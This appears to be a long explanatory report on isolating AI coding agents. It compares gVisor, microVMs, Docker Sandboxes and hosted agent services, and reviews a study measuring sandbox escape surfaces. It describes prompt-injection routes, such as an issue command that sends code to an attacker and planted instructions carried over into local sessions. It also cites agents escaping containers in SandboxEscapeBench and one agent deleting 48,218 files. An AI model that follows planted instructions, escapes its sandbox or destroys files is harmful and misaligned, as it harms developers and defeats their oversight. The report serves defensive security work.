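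A helper called the Gofer manages the container's files and gives the Sentry open file descriptors as needed. The directfs setting lets the Sentry open files itself. The Sentry also runs under seccomp, namespaces and other kernel restrictions. According to gVisor, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to escape the container.

gVisor has two ways of intercepting calls. The default, Systrap, uses seccomp and doesn't need the processor's virtualization features, so it works well on a rented virtual machine. The other uses KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and is usually slower when it has to run inside another virtual machine.

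A developer can check that gVisor is working by running `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's log. The Sentry generates a fictional log with entries such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

gVisor runs only on Linux, and programs inside it can use only the kernel features that its developers have rebuilt. shayon.dev puts the total at around 200 system calls, enough for most applications. gVisor's *Security Model* says the project deliberately leaves out specialised features of particular file systems and network devices. Programs that make many system calls also run more slowly under gVisor, which a developer might notice when an agent installs thousands of small package files.

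gVisor still relies on the host's control groups to prevent resource exhaustion, and it offers little protection against side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from the processor's behaviour.

### MicroVMs give the agent a kernel of its own

A microVM gives the agent its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The agent's system calls go to this kernel, and the processor prevents both the agent and the guest kernel from reading the host's memory. The guest kernel still needs a disk and a network card, so a program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor, imitates simple versions of them. To escape, an attacker would need a flaw in this monitor, in the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines, or in the processor.

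Firecracker, which Amazon open-sourced in 2018, is the best-known microVM monitor and powers Amazon's Lambda service. Its designers wanted to run thousands of short jobs on each server with as little code as possible. Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026) explains that microVMs start faster than ordinary virtual machines because they leave out hardware such as USB and skip the usual firmware startup. Firecracker also lacks direct access to graphics cards, so an agent that uses one to train or run models would need a monitor with more features, such as Cloud Hypervisor.

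Kata Containers runs each workload in a virtual machine with its own kernel but keeps the interface of an ordinary container, so operators can keep their images and container tools. It can use Firecracker or another virtual machine monitor. Apple's Containerization framework, announced in 2025, similarly gives each container on a Mac its own kernel, whereas all the containers in Docker's Linux virtual machine on a Mac normally share one.

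MicroVMs avoid most of gVisor's compatibility gaps because their guest kernel is real Linux. However, they need access to the processor's virtualization features, which not every rented virtual machine provides. They also keep the memory assigned to them, while gVisor can return unused memory to the host as it runs.

It is less clear whether gVisor or a microVM is more secure. shayon.dev ranks microVMs higher, and gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation. But gVisor's *Security Model* argues that virtualization hardware does not by itself make a system safer, because code that emulates devices can be more complex than a system call. Both arguments are about design, and researchers can measure how much host code each sandbox leaves within an agent's reach.

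### Agents that build containers

Many software projects run in containers, so an agent may need a Docker daemon to build an image or start a database container before it can run the tests. But the daemon has to mount file systems and create namespaces, which Docker's default settings forbid inside a container.

Developers usually get around this by mounting the host's Docker socket or by using Docker-in-Docker, which runs a second daemon inside the agent's container in privileged mode. Both methods remove much of the container's protection.

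A second kernel makes the problem much easier. Inside gVisor, the daemon gets the powerful capabilities it needs, but they apply only to the system that the Sentry simulates. According to the tutorial *Docker in a GKE sandbox*, the host doesn't have to grant anything extra. Docker's storage still needs a workaround. The gVisor project recommends keeping the daemon's files in `tmpfs`, an in-memory file system, so large images take up memory. In a microVM, the daemon runs on a normal Linux kernel and doesn't need this workaround.

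### Why Docker chose microVMs

Docker launched Docker Sandboxes in April 2026. Each sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel and Docker daemon. Docker argues in *Why MicroVMs* (2026) that agents need a daemon, that ordinary containers can't provide one safely, and that general-purpose virtual machines start too slowly. Docker could not use Firecracker, which runs only on Linux, because many developers use agents on Macs or Windows laptops. It therefore wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which uses the virtualization built into Linux, macOS and Windows.

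The case against ordinary containers is convincing, but the case against gVisor is weaker. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) lists gVisor among the approaches that don't solve the daemon problem, although gVisor's documentation explains how to run a daemon inside it. The better objection is that gVisor doesn't run on macOS or Windows.

Inside the microVM, the agent runs as an ordinary user but can become root with `sudo`. Docker relies on the virtual machine as the boundary and places few limits on the agent inside it. The agent can freely install system packages and start containers. Everything stored inside the sandbox disappears when the developer deletes it.

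The developer can set the agent's access to the project in three ways. With a direct mount, the default for `sbx run`, the agent edits the real files, and the risk from Git hooks and similar scripts remains. In clone mode, the agent has read-only access to the original repository and works on a private copy, and the developer fetches the agent's changes through Git. This protects the repository from changes but doesn't keep it secret, because the agent can still read untracked files such as `.env`, where developers often store passwords. The developer can also create a sandbox with no project folder, so that the agent works only on files inside the sandbox.

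Docker's documentation describes several connections between the sandbox and the host besides the project folder, although its launch material says that the agent has "no path back to the host". By default, supported agents can write to a store of reusable instructions, called skills, on the host. Several sandboxes mount the same store, so an agent that changed a skill in one might affect agents in another. A sandbox can also write text to the host's clipboard. If the developer registers local MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, those servers run on the host and use the host's Docker.

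Docker's launch post also claims no trade-off in speed or compatibility, but Docker's *Architecture* says the sandboxes use more resources because each one needs a virtual machine and a daemon. The sandboxes don't share images, so two agents working on the same project each store their own copy.

*The Untrusted Autonomous Workload*, by a member of Docker's community programme, reports a test on the author's blog. A build took 1 minute 29 seconds in the sandbox and 1 minute 45 seconds on the host, a difference the author attributes to normal variation. One build in each place can show only that the sandbox didn't slow this project down much.

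The same build ran into a compatibility problem on an Apple Silicon Mac because one component was written for 4-kilobyte memory pages, but the sandbox used 16-kilobyte pages. The build produced all 354 of the site's web pages and then reported a failure, which took half an hour to trace. Network tools can fail as well, because Docker Sandboxes block `ping` and, by default, outgoing UDP traffic. Developers who want their editor inside the sandbox may be better off with a development container, since VirtusLab found that none of the virtual-machine tools it compared supported this.

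## What changes when the agent works on a remote machine?

An agent in a remote workspace works on its own copy of the project rather than in a folder shared with the developer. The agent and the developer normally exchange changes through Git.

### One session from start to finish

Claude Code on the web runs Anthropic's coding agent on machines that Anthropic manages. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a failing test, either in a browser or with `claude --cloud` in a terminal. Anthropic describes roughly these stages:

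1. The control plane allocates a new virtual machine with Ubuntu Linux, about 16 GB of memory and 30 GB of disk.
2. The virtual machine clones (copies) the project from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The clone contains only what the developer has already uploaded, or "pushed", so it lacks any changes that exist only on the laptop.
3. A setup script installs the tools that the project needs. If this takes less than about five minutes, Anthropic saves the resulting disk as a snapshot and starts later sessions from it for about a week.
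4. The agent gets limited credentials. The developer's GitHub token stays on Anthropic's servers, and Git inside the virtual machine uses a substitute that a proxy outside swaps for the real one.
5. The agent edits the code and runs the tests. The developer can close the laptop in the meantime, but can't open a shell in the virtual machine and has to ask the agent to run any command.
6. The agent pushes its work to a branch, which is a separate line of changes. The developer reads the changes and can open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the project.
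7. After a few minutes without activity, the virtual machine pauses with its files saved. The developer's next message wakes it, unless Anthropic has reclaimed it by then.

If Anthropic has reclaimed the machine, the developer gets the conversation back on a new one but loses any commands that were still running, so the agent should push its work before a long break. Deleting a session permanently removes it and its data, while archiving only hides it from the list.

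The review page can omit some of the changes made during the agent's work. According to Anthropic, before the agent pushes anything, the page lists the agent's own edits but not changes made by commands it ran, such as a code formatter. After a push, the page leaves out any changes the agent makes later. A reviewer who wants to know what will enter the project should read the pushed commits.

Codex cloud, OpenAI's equivalent, goes through similar stages. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a container that checks out the project and runs a setup script with internet access before the agent starts work. When the agent finishes, it shows its answer and a list of its changes.

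### What the agent can no longer reach

The agent's commands run on the remote machine, so they can't read the SSH keys in the developer's home folder, add a line to the developer's `~/.zshrc` or connect to a device on the office network. If the agent that deleted 48,218 files had been working remotely, it could have ruined only its own copy of the project. Because the laptop's files aren't on the remote machine, a remote workspace needs no kernel rules to protect them.

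Some features weaken this separation. Remote Control, for example, lets a developer steer Claude Code from the same website and mobile app as cloud sessions, but the agent runs on the developer's own machine, with access to that machine's files and network. A developer who mistakes it for a cloud session doesn't get the protection of a separate machine.

Uploading is another exception. If a project has no remote copy, or if Anthropic's GitHub app isn't installed on it, `claude --cloud` uploads the local repository. The upload can include the history of every branch and any uncommitted changes to files that Git tracks. On macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env` or `id_rsa`, but on native Windows it sends them. On every platform, the uploaded history can include a password that somebody committed years ago.

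When the developer downloads the agent's branch and runs the tests, the agent's code runs on the laptop with the developer's rights. Git doesn't copy hooks between repositories, so a hook that the agent planted in the remote copy stays there, which is safer than a shared folder. But it does copy package installation scripts, test files and editor settings. The laptop's safety therefore depends partly on the review in step 6, or on running the downloaded code in a local sandbox.

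Developers can also bring back the conversation. The command `claude --teleport` copies a cloud session into the terminal, where the agent continues with whatever access the local installation gives it. If the agent read a planted instruction in the cloud, the copied conversation could carry that instruction to a local agent that can reach more data worth stealing.

### What travels with the agent

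An agent has to read code to fix it, so the source code must be available wherever the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows how an attacker could exploit this. A developer asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that includes a command supposedly reproducing the bug, but the command sends the latest commit to the attacker's server. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker got only a commit message, but a similar command could send private code. The attack works equally well on a remote machine and on a laptop, but it needs network access, which Codex cloud blocks for the agent by default.

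Tokens and passwords also reach the remote machine unless the service keeps them out. In Claude Code's cloud environments, any command can read ordinary environment variables, and so can anyone else who uses the same environment. Codex cloud has a separate category of secrets, which it gives to the setup script and removes before the agent starts. According to GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent can read the secrets that a company assigns to agents, but not those the company stores for its other automated jobs.

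The right to push changes is probably the most consequential permission, because many companies automatically build and release whatever enters their main branch. GitHub's agent can push to only one branch, and it can't run `git push` itself or approve or merge its own pull request. The person who requested the work can't approve it either, so if a project requires approval, a second person must give it. By default, automated jobs don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access allows them.

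Anthropic leaves more to the customer. Its proxy blocks agents from deleting branches or pushing tags, which often mark releases, but it doesn't limit which branches an agent can push to. The customer has to set that limit with GitHub's branch protection rules. Without them, an agent could push straight to the main branch, even from a well-isolated virtual machine.

Even a comment from the agent can have effects outside the workspace. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers. It posts the replies from the developer's GitHub account, labelled as Claude Code's. Some companies use tools such as Atlantis that change cloud infrastructure in response to comments. Anthropic warns that the agent's replies can trigger these tools, and suggests turning the feature off in projects where a comment can deploy something.

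### Agent services, sandbox APIs and self-hosted workspaces

Claude Code on the web, Codex cloud and GitHub's cloud agent are hosted agent services. The provider supplies the agent, the control plane and the machine, and the customer mostly chooses settings. This option is the least work for customers, but they can't replace the isolation mechanism and may not learn what it is.

A developer's own program has more control when it uses a hosted sandbox through an API, such as those sold by E2B and Daytona. The program requests a sandbox, sends it files and commands, collects the results and then deletes the sandbox. The developer can use any agent. OpenAI offers something similar for applications built on its agent software. According to OpenAI, the application can supply input files, choose a container size and list setup commands, and the agent won't start if a setup command fails.

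Unlike services that stop when a setup step fails, GitHub's cloud agent skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. This is convenient when the missing piece is a code formatter, but it would be dangerous if a company used a setup step to install its own security restrictions.

In a self-hosted workspace, the company runs the machines itself, in its own data centre or cloud account. With Coder, a well-known product of this kind, administrators write templates, and Coder's control plane creates workspaces from them. A template can specify a container, a Kubernetes pod (a group of one or more containers that run together) or a full virtual machine. The company's template and network therefore determine how strongly the workspace isolates an agent, how long it keeps files and which servers the agent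 can contact.

### How the hosted services compare

The main hosted agent services differ in what they keep and how much of the internet they open:

| Service | What confines the agent | What remains after a task | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's cloud agent on GitHub Actions | A new virtual machine | Nothing in the environment | GitHub and a list of package sources |
| GitHub's cloud agent in a cloud sandbox | Engine not named in GitHub's setup guide | A session that the user can resume | Not stated in the setup guide |
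| Codex cloud | A container, with no engine named | Cached container state for up to 12 hours | Open during setup, then off for the agent |
| Claude Code on the web | A new virtual machine, with no monitor named | A paused machine until Anthropic reclaims it | Package registries and other listed sites |

GitHub has two rows because its agent can run in two places. One is GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs, where the agent uses the standard `ubuntu-latest` machine unless an organisation chooses another. GitHub creates a new virtual machine for each job, except on its single-CPU machines, which are containers that share a virtual machine. When the session ends, GitHub destroys the environment so that nothing carries over to the next run.

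GitHub's agent can also run in a newer "cloud sandbox", which GitHub describes as faster and lighter. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a page on a personal website, reports that Copilot's cloud environments run on Microsoft's Azure Container Apps Sandboxes. This is second-hand, so a company that needs a particular mechanism should check with GitHub. It should also ask about network limits, because GitHub says the agent's firewall works only within the GitHub Actions environment.

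OpenAI's descriptions of Codex cloud leave a similar gap. *Agent approvals & security* says that the agent runs in "isolated OpenAI-managed containers", while a description of the company's business plan offers customers "larger virtual machines" for cloud tasks. Both could be true, for example if each container runs inside a virtual machine. But a customer can't tell from the word "container" alone whether an agent shares a kernel with another tenant's agent.

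E2B and Daytona both sell sandboxes through an API. E2B uses microVMs, while Daytona's default installation used plain containers when Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested it. Daytona's developers moved the project into private repositories in June 2026, according to Prasakis, which may make its isolation mechanism harder to check. Outsiders can still test a sandbox from inside, but they can't compare the result with the current source code.

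A service that creates a new machine for each session can still reuse state from an earlier one. Claude Code's setup snapshot lasts for about seven days, and Codex keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours. If the setup script installs a package that an attacker has compromised, sessions that start from the cached copy could still contain the malicious code after the maintainers remove the bad version. On OpenAI's Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares the cache, so colleagues would receive the same package. A team that learns of such an attack should reset the cache as well as update the package.

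### Trusting the provider and the control plane

Moving an agent from a laptop to another company's machine means trusting that company with a copy of the source code, at least for the length of the session, and often with the credentials that go with it. Some customers' existing arrangements don't allow this. For example, Anthropic doesn't offer cloud sessions to organisations that have its Zero Data Retention option or its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, or to those that manage their own encryption keys.

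A remote session also copies the project's data to wherever the provider's machines are, which could break a company's promise to its customers, or its legal duty, to keep their data in one country. Network requests then come from the provider's machines too. If an agent in Anthropic's cloud needs to call one of the company's internal services using a key stored with Anthropic, that service has to accept connections from the internet. The company might therefore have to expose a service that an agent on an office laptop could have reached privately.

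Data can still leave a session after its internet access is turned off. The agent program still has to communicate with the model, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave the virtual machine through this connection. Requests to GitHub also take a separate route that the network setting doesn't control. Even the strictest network setting therefore can't ensure that a company's code stays away from the provider.

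The control plane is attractive to attackers because it can create sessions and change their settings. A developer can send a new instruction to a running Claude Code session from any computer where they have logged in, and the session doesn't check which machine the instruction comes from. This helps when a long task needs a correction, but a thief with the developer's login could probably also direct the agent without breaking into its virtual machine. GitHub limits who can steer its agent by accepting tasks only from users with write access to the project and hiding everyone else's comments from the agent.

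OpenAI uses separate keys to limit what the agent can do to the control plane. The customer's application has a key that can start sessions and, with extra permissions, manage stored credentials. A machine supplied by the customer gets a different key, which can only connect it to the service. The agent's code can read this second key, so OpenAI tells customers to keep the application's key off the machine. A hostile agent could steal the machine's key but couldn't use it to start more sessions.

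Administrators don't always control the network settings their colleagues choose. On GitHub, each project decides by default how to use the agent's firewall, but an organisation's owners can turn it on for every project and stop projects from adding exceptions. Anthropic lets owners create a shared environment with a fixed list of allowed sites, but has no allowlist that they can impose on all members' personal environments. A company with a strict network policy would therefore have to check that its developers use the shared environment.

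### Running remote workspaces in-house

Self-hosting reduces this dependence on a provider, but the company must then isolate the agent itself. For example, Claude Code's cloud sessions can run on a customer's own machines, but Anthropic says the customer is responsible for isolation there. The customer restricts network traffic and supplies the Git credentials, and can't use Anthropic's feature for keeping other API keys out of the machine. The provider may also still run the control plane, so self-hosting the workspace doesn't necessarily make the whole system private.

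GitHub's agent can also run on self-hosted machines. Companies do this partly to give it access to internal systems, which an agent on a laptop might have but an ordinary cloud agent lacks. GitHub's built-in firewall doesn't work on these machines, and GitHub blocks the agent from running unless the company turns the firewall off. The company then has to build its own network controls. Without them, an agent that follows a planted instruction may be able to make unrestricted connections from inside the company network. GitHub recommends using each machine for a single job and then discarding it, so that an attacker can't leave anything behind for the next job.

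OpenAI has also moved towards environments that customers control. In June 2026 it announced plans to buy Ona, which provides cloud development environments. OpenAI said that Ona's technology would let Codex keep working in a customer's cloud after the developer closes their laptop, and that the customer would decide what the agent can access and how the system records its activity.

A company that already uses Kubernetes can build its agents' workspaces with Agent Sandbox, an open-source project from the Kubernetes community. Kubernetes normally manages pods as interchangeable copies and starts a new one when one fails. An agent's workspace can't be replaced this way because it holds unfinished work that no other copy has. Agent Sandbox adds a new type of object, called a Sandbox, which represents a single pod with a stable name and storage that can survive a restart.

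An operator describes the pod's image, storage and limits in a template, and an application can request a sandbox from that template when an agent needs one. The project's controller, a program that runs inside the company's Kubernetes system, creates and manages the pod. The controller does much of what a commercial provider's control plane does, but the company decides where it runs and who can send it requests.

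Agent Sandbox doesn't supply its own isolation mechanism. The operator can add a second kernel by choosing gVisor or Kata Containers as the runtime for the pods. Otherwise, the agent may run in an ordinary container that shares a kernel with the company's other workloads. Kubernetes also lets pods connect to one another and to the internet until the operator adds a policy that forbids it. The operator must install security updates for the host, the runtime and the controller, which a hosted service would handle.

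## How strong is each boundary when it is measured?

Most claims about how well a sandbox isolates an agent are based on its design, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried to measure isolation. In May 2026 they ran five sandbox products on the same server and compared them in six ways. E2B, Arrakis and microsandbox each put the agent in a microVM, gVisor used a substitute kernel, and Daytona used containers that share the host's kernel.

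### Five products on one server

Each product relies on an engine, the component that does the isolating. E2B uses Firecracker, Arrakis uses Cloud Hypervisor, microsandbox uses a virtual machine monitor called libkrun, and Daytona uses runc. gVisor is both the product and the engine. The distinction matters because a company can weaken a strong engine by configuring it badly or continuing to ship an old version.

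Three of the six measures come from tests on running sandboxes. They cover the risky kernel features a program inside can reach, the details it can learn about the host, and the extra Linux protections an operator can add. The other three come from public records and cover the engine's known flaws, how long fixes take to reach users, and developers' automated testing for new flaws.

The study assumes a single operator who runs hostile code on their own server, in a sandbox with no network access. It labels this setup T0.H2.N2, using a scheme from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that classifies sandboxes by how far they restrict a model's tools, host access and network access.

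The first two measures gave these results:

| Product | What confines the agent | Risky kernel features reachable, out of 14 | Host details leaked, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 5 | 2 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 11 | 0 |
| Daytona | Container in privileged mode | 11 | 10 |
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 12 | 1 |

### Why a microVM product scored worst on reachable features

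The 14 features include creating a user namespace, mounting a file system, adding a key to the kernel's keyring and opening `/dev/kvm`, the device file that programs use to run virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov linked the features to flaws that attackers could once have exploited, the oldest from 2013.

Each test checks only whether a feature responds. An up-to-date kernel no longer contains the old flaws, so a program that reaches the feature would have to exploit a new flaw in the same code and get past any other protection on the server. The score therefore counts the places where the agent could reach a new flaw if one existed, and doesn't measure how many exist.

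The tests ran inside each sandbox, so in a microVM they tested the guest kernel. Daytona and microsandbox both scored 11, but in Daytona the features belonged to the host's kernel, and an attacker who exploited one could take over the server. In microsandbox, the attacker would gain control of the guest kernel and would still have to break out of the virtual machine.

This largely explains how Arrakis could have the highest score. A microVM with a full-featured guest kernel will score badly even if its outer boundary is sound. The paper isn't entirely consistent, because it also attributes Arrakis's score to a seccomp filter on the host, which can't change which guest kernel features a program reaches.

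One of Arrakis's 12 features does affect the host. A program in the sandbox could open `/dev/kvm`, and the device returned genuine responses when Andronchik and Lokhmakov sent it three harmless queries. The program could probably start a second virtual machine inside the first, but they chose not to try this. The host's virtualization code must support any inner machine, which exposes more of that code to attack. They couldn't tell whether Arrakis's developers had enabled the feature on purpose or left it on by accident.

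For products with a second kernel, the number of system calls the isolating program can make to the host is a more useful measure. Firecracker's filter allows 55, and gVisor's filter allows the Sentry 84. Daytona's containers had no filter, so the agent could send any system call directly to the host's kernel.

### What a program can learn about the host

The leak tests read files that describe parts of the machine, such as its processor, memory and disks, and compare them with the host's files. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran all 140 checks, 28 for each product, in less than half a second, so the host had little time to change between checks.

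Arrakis revealed only the processor's brand and model, because Cloud Hypervisor passes them through by default, though an operator can turn this off. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and the name of its hardware, because the Sentry doesn't yet imitate the two files that contain them. On a rented server, the hardware name can identify the cloud provider.

Most of Daytona's ten leaks occur because the sandbox shares the host's kernel. They reveal the exact kernel version and the processor's microcode version, which help an attacker work out which security fixes the host lacks. They also reveal the host's disk serial numbers, which would let a program recognise the same server later. This information makes an attack easier to prepare, but does not itself let a program escape the sandbox.

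One of Daytona's ten leaks depends on whether the host has a leftover disk attachment, and the test for it gave a different result in an earlier run on the same server. Without that leak, Daytona would have had nine leaks and received no verdict instead of failing. Under the study's cut-offs, a product passes with no leaks, passes with reservations at one or two, and fails at ten or more, with no verdict for three to nine. Because the study tested only five products, these cut-offs may partly reflect those products' results.

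### Which protections an operator can add

An operator may want to add ordinary Linux protections to a sandbox in case its main boundary fails. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven: seccomp, AppArmor, SELinux, user namespaces, reduced Linux capabilities, the `no_new_privs` flag and a limit on the number of processes. Their server used AppArmor instead of SELinux, which left six to examine.

By default, gVisor applied four of these protections, E2B two, Arrakis and Daytona one each, and microsandbox none. These counts don't rank the sandboxes fairly, because gVisor relies on the protections as part of its basic design, while a microVM has a separate boundary and uses them only as a backup.

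The study instead compares the products by how many protections an operator can't add without changing the source code. There were none for the three microVM products, one for gVisor and five for Daytona. Four of Daytona's five were unavailable because its software always starts containers in privileged mode. The fifth was the process limit. Daytona had no setting for it, so an operator had no easy way to contain a script that kept starting copies of itself.

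These results are based on reading each product's source code and configuration. Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't test whether the products would still work with the protections added. They suspect that user namespaces in particular could stop a microVM from starting, because a namespace would remove the access to the host's virtualization features that a microVM normally needs.

Small details of a test can also change its result. In earlier runs, Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked only the main thread of Cloud Hypervisor's process and concluded that the process had no seccomp filter. When they checked every thread, they found a filter on 32 of the 33, including those that handle the guest's requests.

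### Published flaws and what they count

Public records of flaws in the same products give a different picture. This table covers flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail.

| Engine and product | Published flaws | Flaws the study classed as escapes | Version in use in May 2026 | Public fuzzing |
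|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | Continuously updated | Continuous |
| Firecracker in self-hosted E2B | 2 | 2 | Unchanged for 399 days, a doubtful figure | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor in Arrakis | 2 | 1 | Unchanged for at least 471 days | Tests written but not run regularly |
| libkrun in microsandbox | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months | None |
| runc in Daytona | 4 | 4 | Current | Two narrow tests |

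runc has the worst record. Three of its four flaws appeared together in November 2025, and they involved the same kind of mistake in setting up a container's file systems that its developers had fixed in 2019 and 2023. Over its whole history, 13 of its 16 published flaws were possible escapes. This fits the design, since runc prepares a container on the host's own kernel and a mistake there can expose the host directly.

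The Firecracker figure should not count one of its two flaws as a way out, because an agent inside the microVM would have to escape some other way before it could use that flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw as usable by someone who already has an account on the host and can write to certain Firecracker folders. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that the affected component, the jailer, is a second line of defence in case somebody breaks out of the microVM.

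The other flaw might have let an agent escape its sandbox. NIST's *CVE-2026-5747*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, places it in the part of Firecracker that connects a guest to its virtual devices. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), from another public database, lists extra conditions for running code on the host, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. In April 2026, the GCVE entry recorded no known attacks using the flaw.

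Andronchik and Lokhmakov argue that a small attack surface doesn't guarantee few escapes, because Firecracker had the tightest filter in the study and both of its flaws were escapes. The argument still holds after the correction, but with one example instead of two. The filter limits the requests Firecracker can make to the host's kernel. It can't prevent a mistake in Firecracker's own code, but it can limit what an attacker does after exploiting one.

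The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws in the same two years, compared with 11 for all five engines together. Many of the kernel flaws don't endanger containers because they are in code that a program in a container can't reach, such as drivers for hardware the server doesn't have. But any flaw that an ordinary program can reach also endangers a container, unless a seccomp filter or another restriction blocks access to it. In a microVM, the same flaw would affect the guest kernel first. gVisor avoids most of these flaws because the Sentry handles the agent's system calls itself.

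### How far products lagged behind fixes

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. Because they keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, it is hard to tell from these dates how fast they worked.

gVisor's developers release the fix first and announce the flaw much later. For its four most recent flaws, users could install the fix between 165 and 458 days before the public announcement. Operators who updated regularly had protection throughout, while those who stayed on an old release had no public warning that they needed to update.

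The longer delays came from the products. Arrakis had used version 44.0 of Cloud Hypervisor since 4 February 2025, at least 471 days before the study, and Cloud Hypervisor's developers had put out 12 newer releases in that time. Arrakis had been exposed to known flaws for less time. It had gone about 90 days without the fix for a serious information leak and about a week without the fix for a possible escape.

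For self-hosted E2B, the study reports that the default Firecracker version, a build of 1.14.1, had not changed for 399 days, since 17 April 2025. That date is probably wrong. According to INCIBE, version 1.14.1 fixes the jailer flaw, which became public on 23 January 2026. If Firecracker's developers released the fix that day, as the study says, version 1.14.1 didn't exist in April 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *fc-versions*, a catalogue entry for E2B's collection of Firecracker builds, also shows that E2B created the collection only in December 2025. On this evidence, E2B had used the version for about 118 days at most.

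More importantly, and regardless of that date, an operator who installed E2B with its default settings in late May 2026 would have received version 1.14.1, which had a publicly known flaw. NIST lists that version as affected by the possible escape, and the fix had been available for at least 44 days. The study couldn't check E2B's cloud service because E2B doesn't publish which version the service runs.

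Daytona did well on this measure despite its weak boundary because its standard installation uses the runc that comes with Docker, which had all the recent fixes. An operator who installed runc from Ubuntu's package archive would have done worse. Ubuntu had declined to fix the three November 2025 flaws there, calling the changes too intrusive.

A buyer therefore has to ask about the isolation mechanism and the update policy separately. Arrakis has a stronger type of boundary than Daytona, but it lacked published fixes for Cloud Hypervisor, while Daytona had all the recent fixes for runc. Version age is the easiest of the study's results to change. An update could bring Arrakis's copy of Cloud Hypervisor up to date in a day, while Daytona would need a different isolation mechanism to stop sharing the host's kernel.

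### Which engines get continuous fuzzing

Fuzzing helps show whether an engine with few published flaws actually has few flaws or has just not been examined much. The best evidence comes from a fuzzer that runs continuously and publishes its results. Of the five engines, only gVisor has one. The Linux kernel also has one, which benefits every sandbox that relies on the kernel.

Cloud Hypervisor's developers have written 18 fuzzing tests, but their automated checks confirm only that the tests compile. In the study's example, one of the 18 covers the virtual disk code that contained a possible escape from Cloud Hypervisor, but a security specialist from Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolation, found that flaw by hand. Regular fuzzing might have found it sooner.

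runc has two fuzzing tests, which cover only a small part of its code. The study found no public fuzzing at all for Firecracker or libkrun. AWS probably fuzzes Firecracker privately, and Google and Meta may do the same for the engines they work on, so the public record sets only a minimum.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also traced five recent flaws in gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because developers often fix the flaws their own fuzzers find without announcing them, so the announced flaws are disproportionately ones the fuzzers missed.

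libkrun is the hardest engine to judge. It has no published flaws, but also no public fuzzing and no independent academic study that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could find. They left it out of their ranking by published flaws, since the zero may only mean that nobody has looked. For the same reason, microsandbox's good results on leaks and updates say little about whether an attacker could break out of it.

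None of the five products had both a microVM and continuous public fuzzing. Only gVisor passed the study's escape-resistance test without reservations, and no product passed all four of the study's tests, which cover escape, leaks, added protections and updates.

### What an ordinary container would probably score

Daytona was the only container product in the study, and it ran its containers in privileged mode. Its results therefore don't show how well a container with the standard protections can isolate an agent.

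The study's data suggest that an ordinary Docker container would probably have scored eight or lower rather than Daytona's 11, close to E2B's seven. A program in Daytona could reach every feature except three device files. Docker's default profile would also have blocked it from creating a user namespace, mounting a file system and using the keyring. Most of the protections that Daytona lacked would also have been available in an ordinary container.

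Other results would have changed less. Docker's default profile still lets 361 system calls through to the host's kernel without conditions. (Linux is usually said to have about 340, but the profile also lists variants for different types of processor.) The container would still expose the host's kernel version and most of the other details that Daytona leaked. It would also use runc, which has had flaws that could let code escape the container, although running the container without root privileges could reduce the damage from some of them.

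An ordinary container should therefore fall between Daytona and the products with a second kernel, but the study doesn't show how close it is to either. A team deciding whether to harden its containers or move to microVMs would need that measurement.

### Other tenants and later versions

The study's threat model excludes attacks between customers on the same server, so a high score for any of the five products doesn't show that a provider can safely run two companies' agents on one server. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a 2023 study of Firecracker in which Weissman and colleagues found one such attack, a variant of a processor attack that could leak data between microVMs but didn't work on the same kind of hardware without them.

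Andronchik and Lokhmakov also didn't try to break out of any of the products, so they inferred their verdicts on escape from design and past flaws. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes SandboxEscapeBench, a March 2026 test of AI agents by the University of Oxford and AISI. It reports that frontier models escaped from some containers with known weaknesses but found no new flaws.

The results describe the products as they stood in May 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov called their published code "part 1" and planned further work on each product's default settings, network limits and handling of secrets, along with more tests on live installations. No second part appears to have come out by early October 2026.

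Daytona may now offer a stronger boundary, since Prasakis listed it in October under both microVMs and shared-kernel containers. Arrakis and E2B may also have changed the versions they use, and an operator can check the version in a self-hosted installation in a few minutes.

### No direct comparison with kernel rules

None of the five products is a kernel-capability sandbox, and existing work on such sandboxes doesn't provide the missing comparison. Wang and Zheng discuss Docker, gVisor and Firecracker as related designs, but their ten checks tested only whether Sandlock enforced its own rules.

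The study's measures allow some predictions about a Landlock sandbox. It shares the host's kernel, so kernel flaws would threaten it as they threaten a container. The number of risky features a program inside could reach would depend mainly on the seccomp filter the launcher adds. A strict filter could leave fewer than Docker's default profile, while Landlock alone would leave many more. The program could also read the host's real hardware details unless the file rules hid them.

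In other respects a Landlock sandbox might do better than a container. It doesn't need runc to set up file systems, so it avoids the mistakes behind most of runc's recent flaws. Its enforcement code is part of the Linux kernel, which has continuous public fuzzing. But launchers such as nono and Claude Code have their own code and release schedules, and their developers could fall behind on updates, as Arrakis's did. Nobody has yet run the same tests on such a launcher as on the five products.

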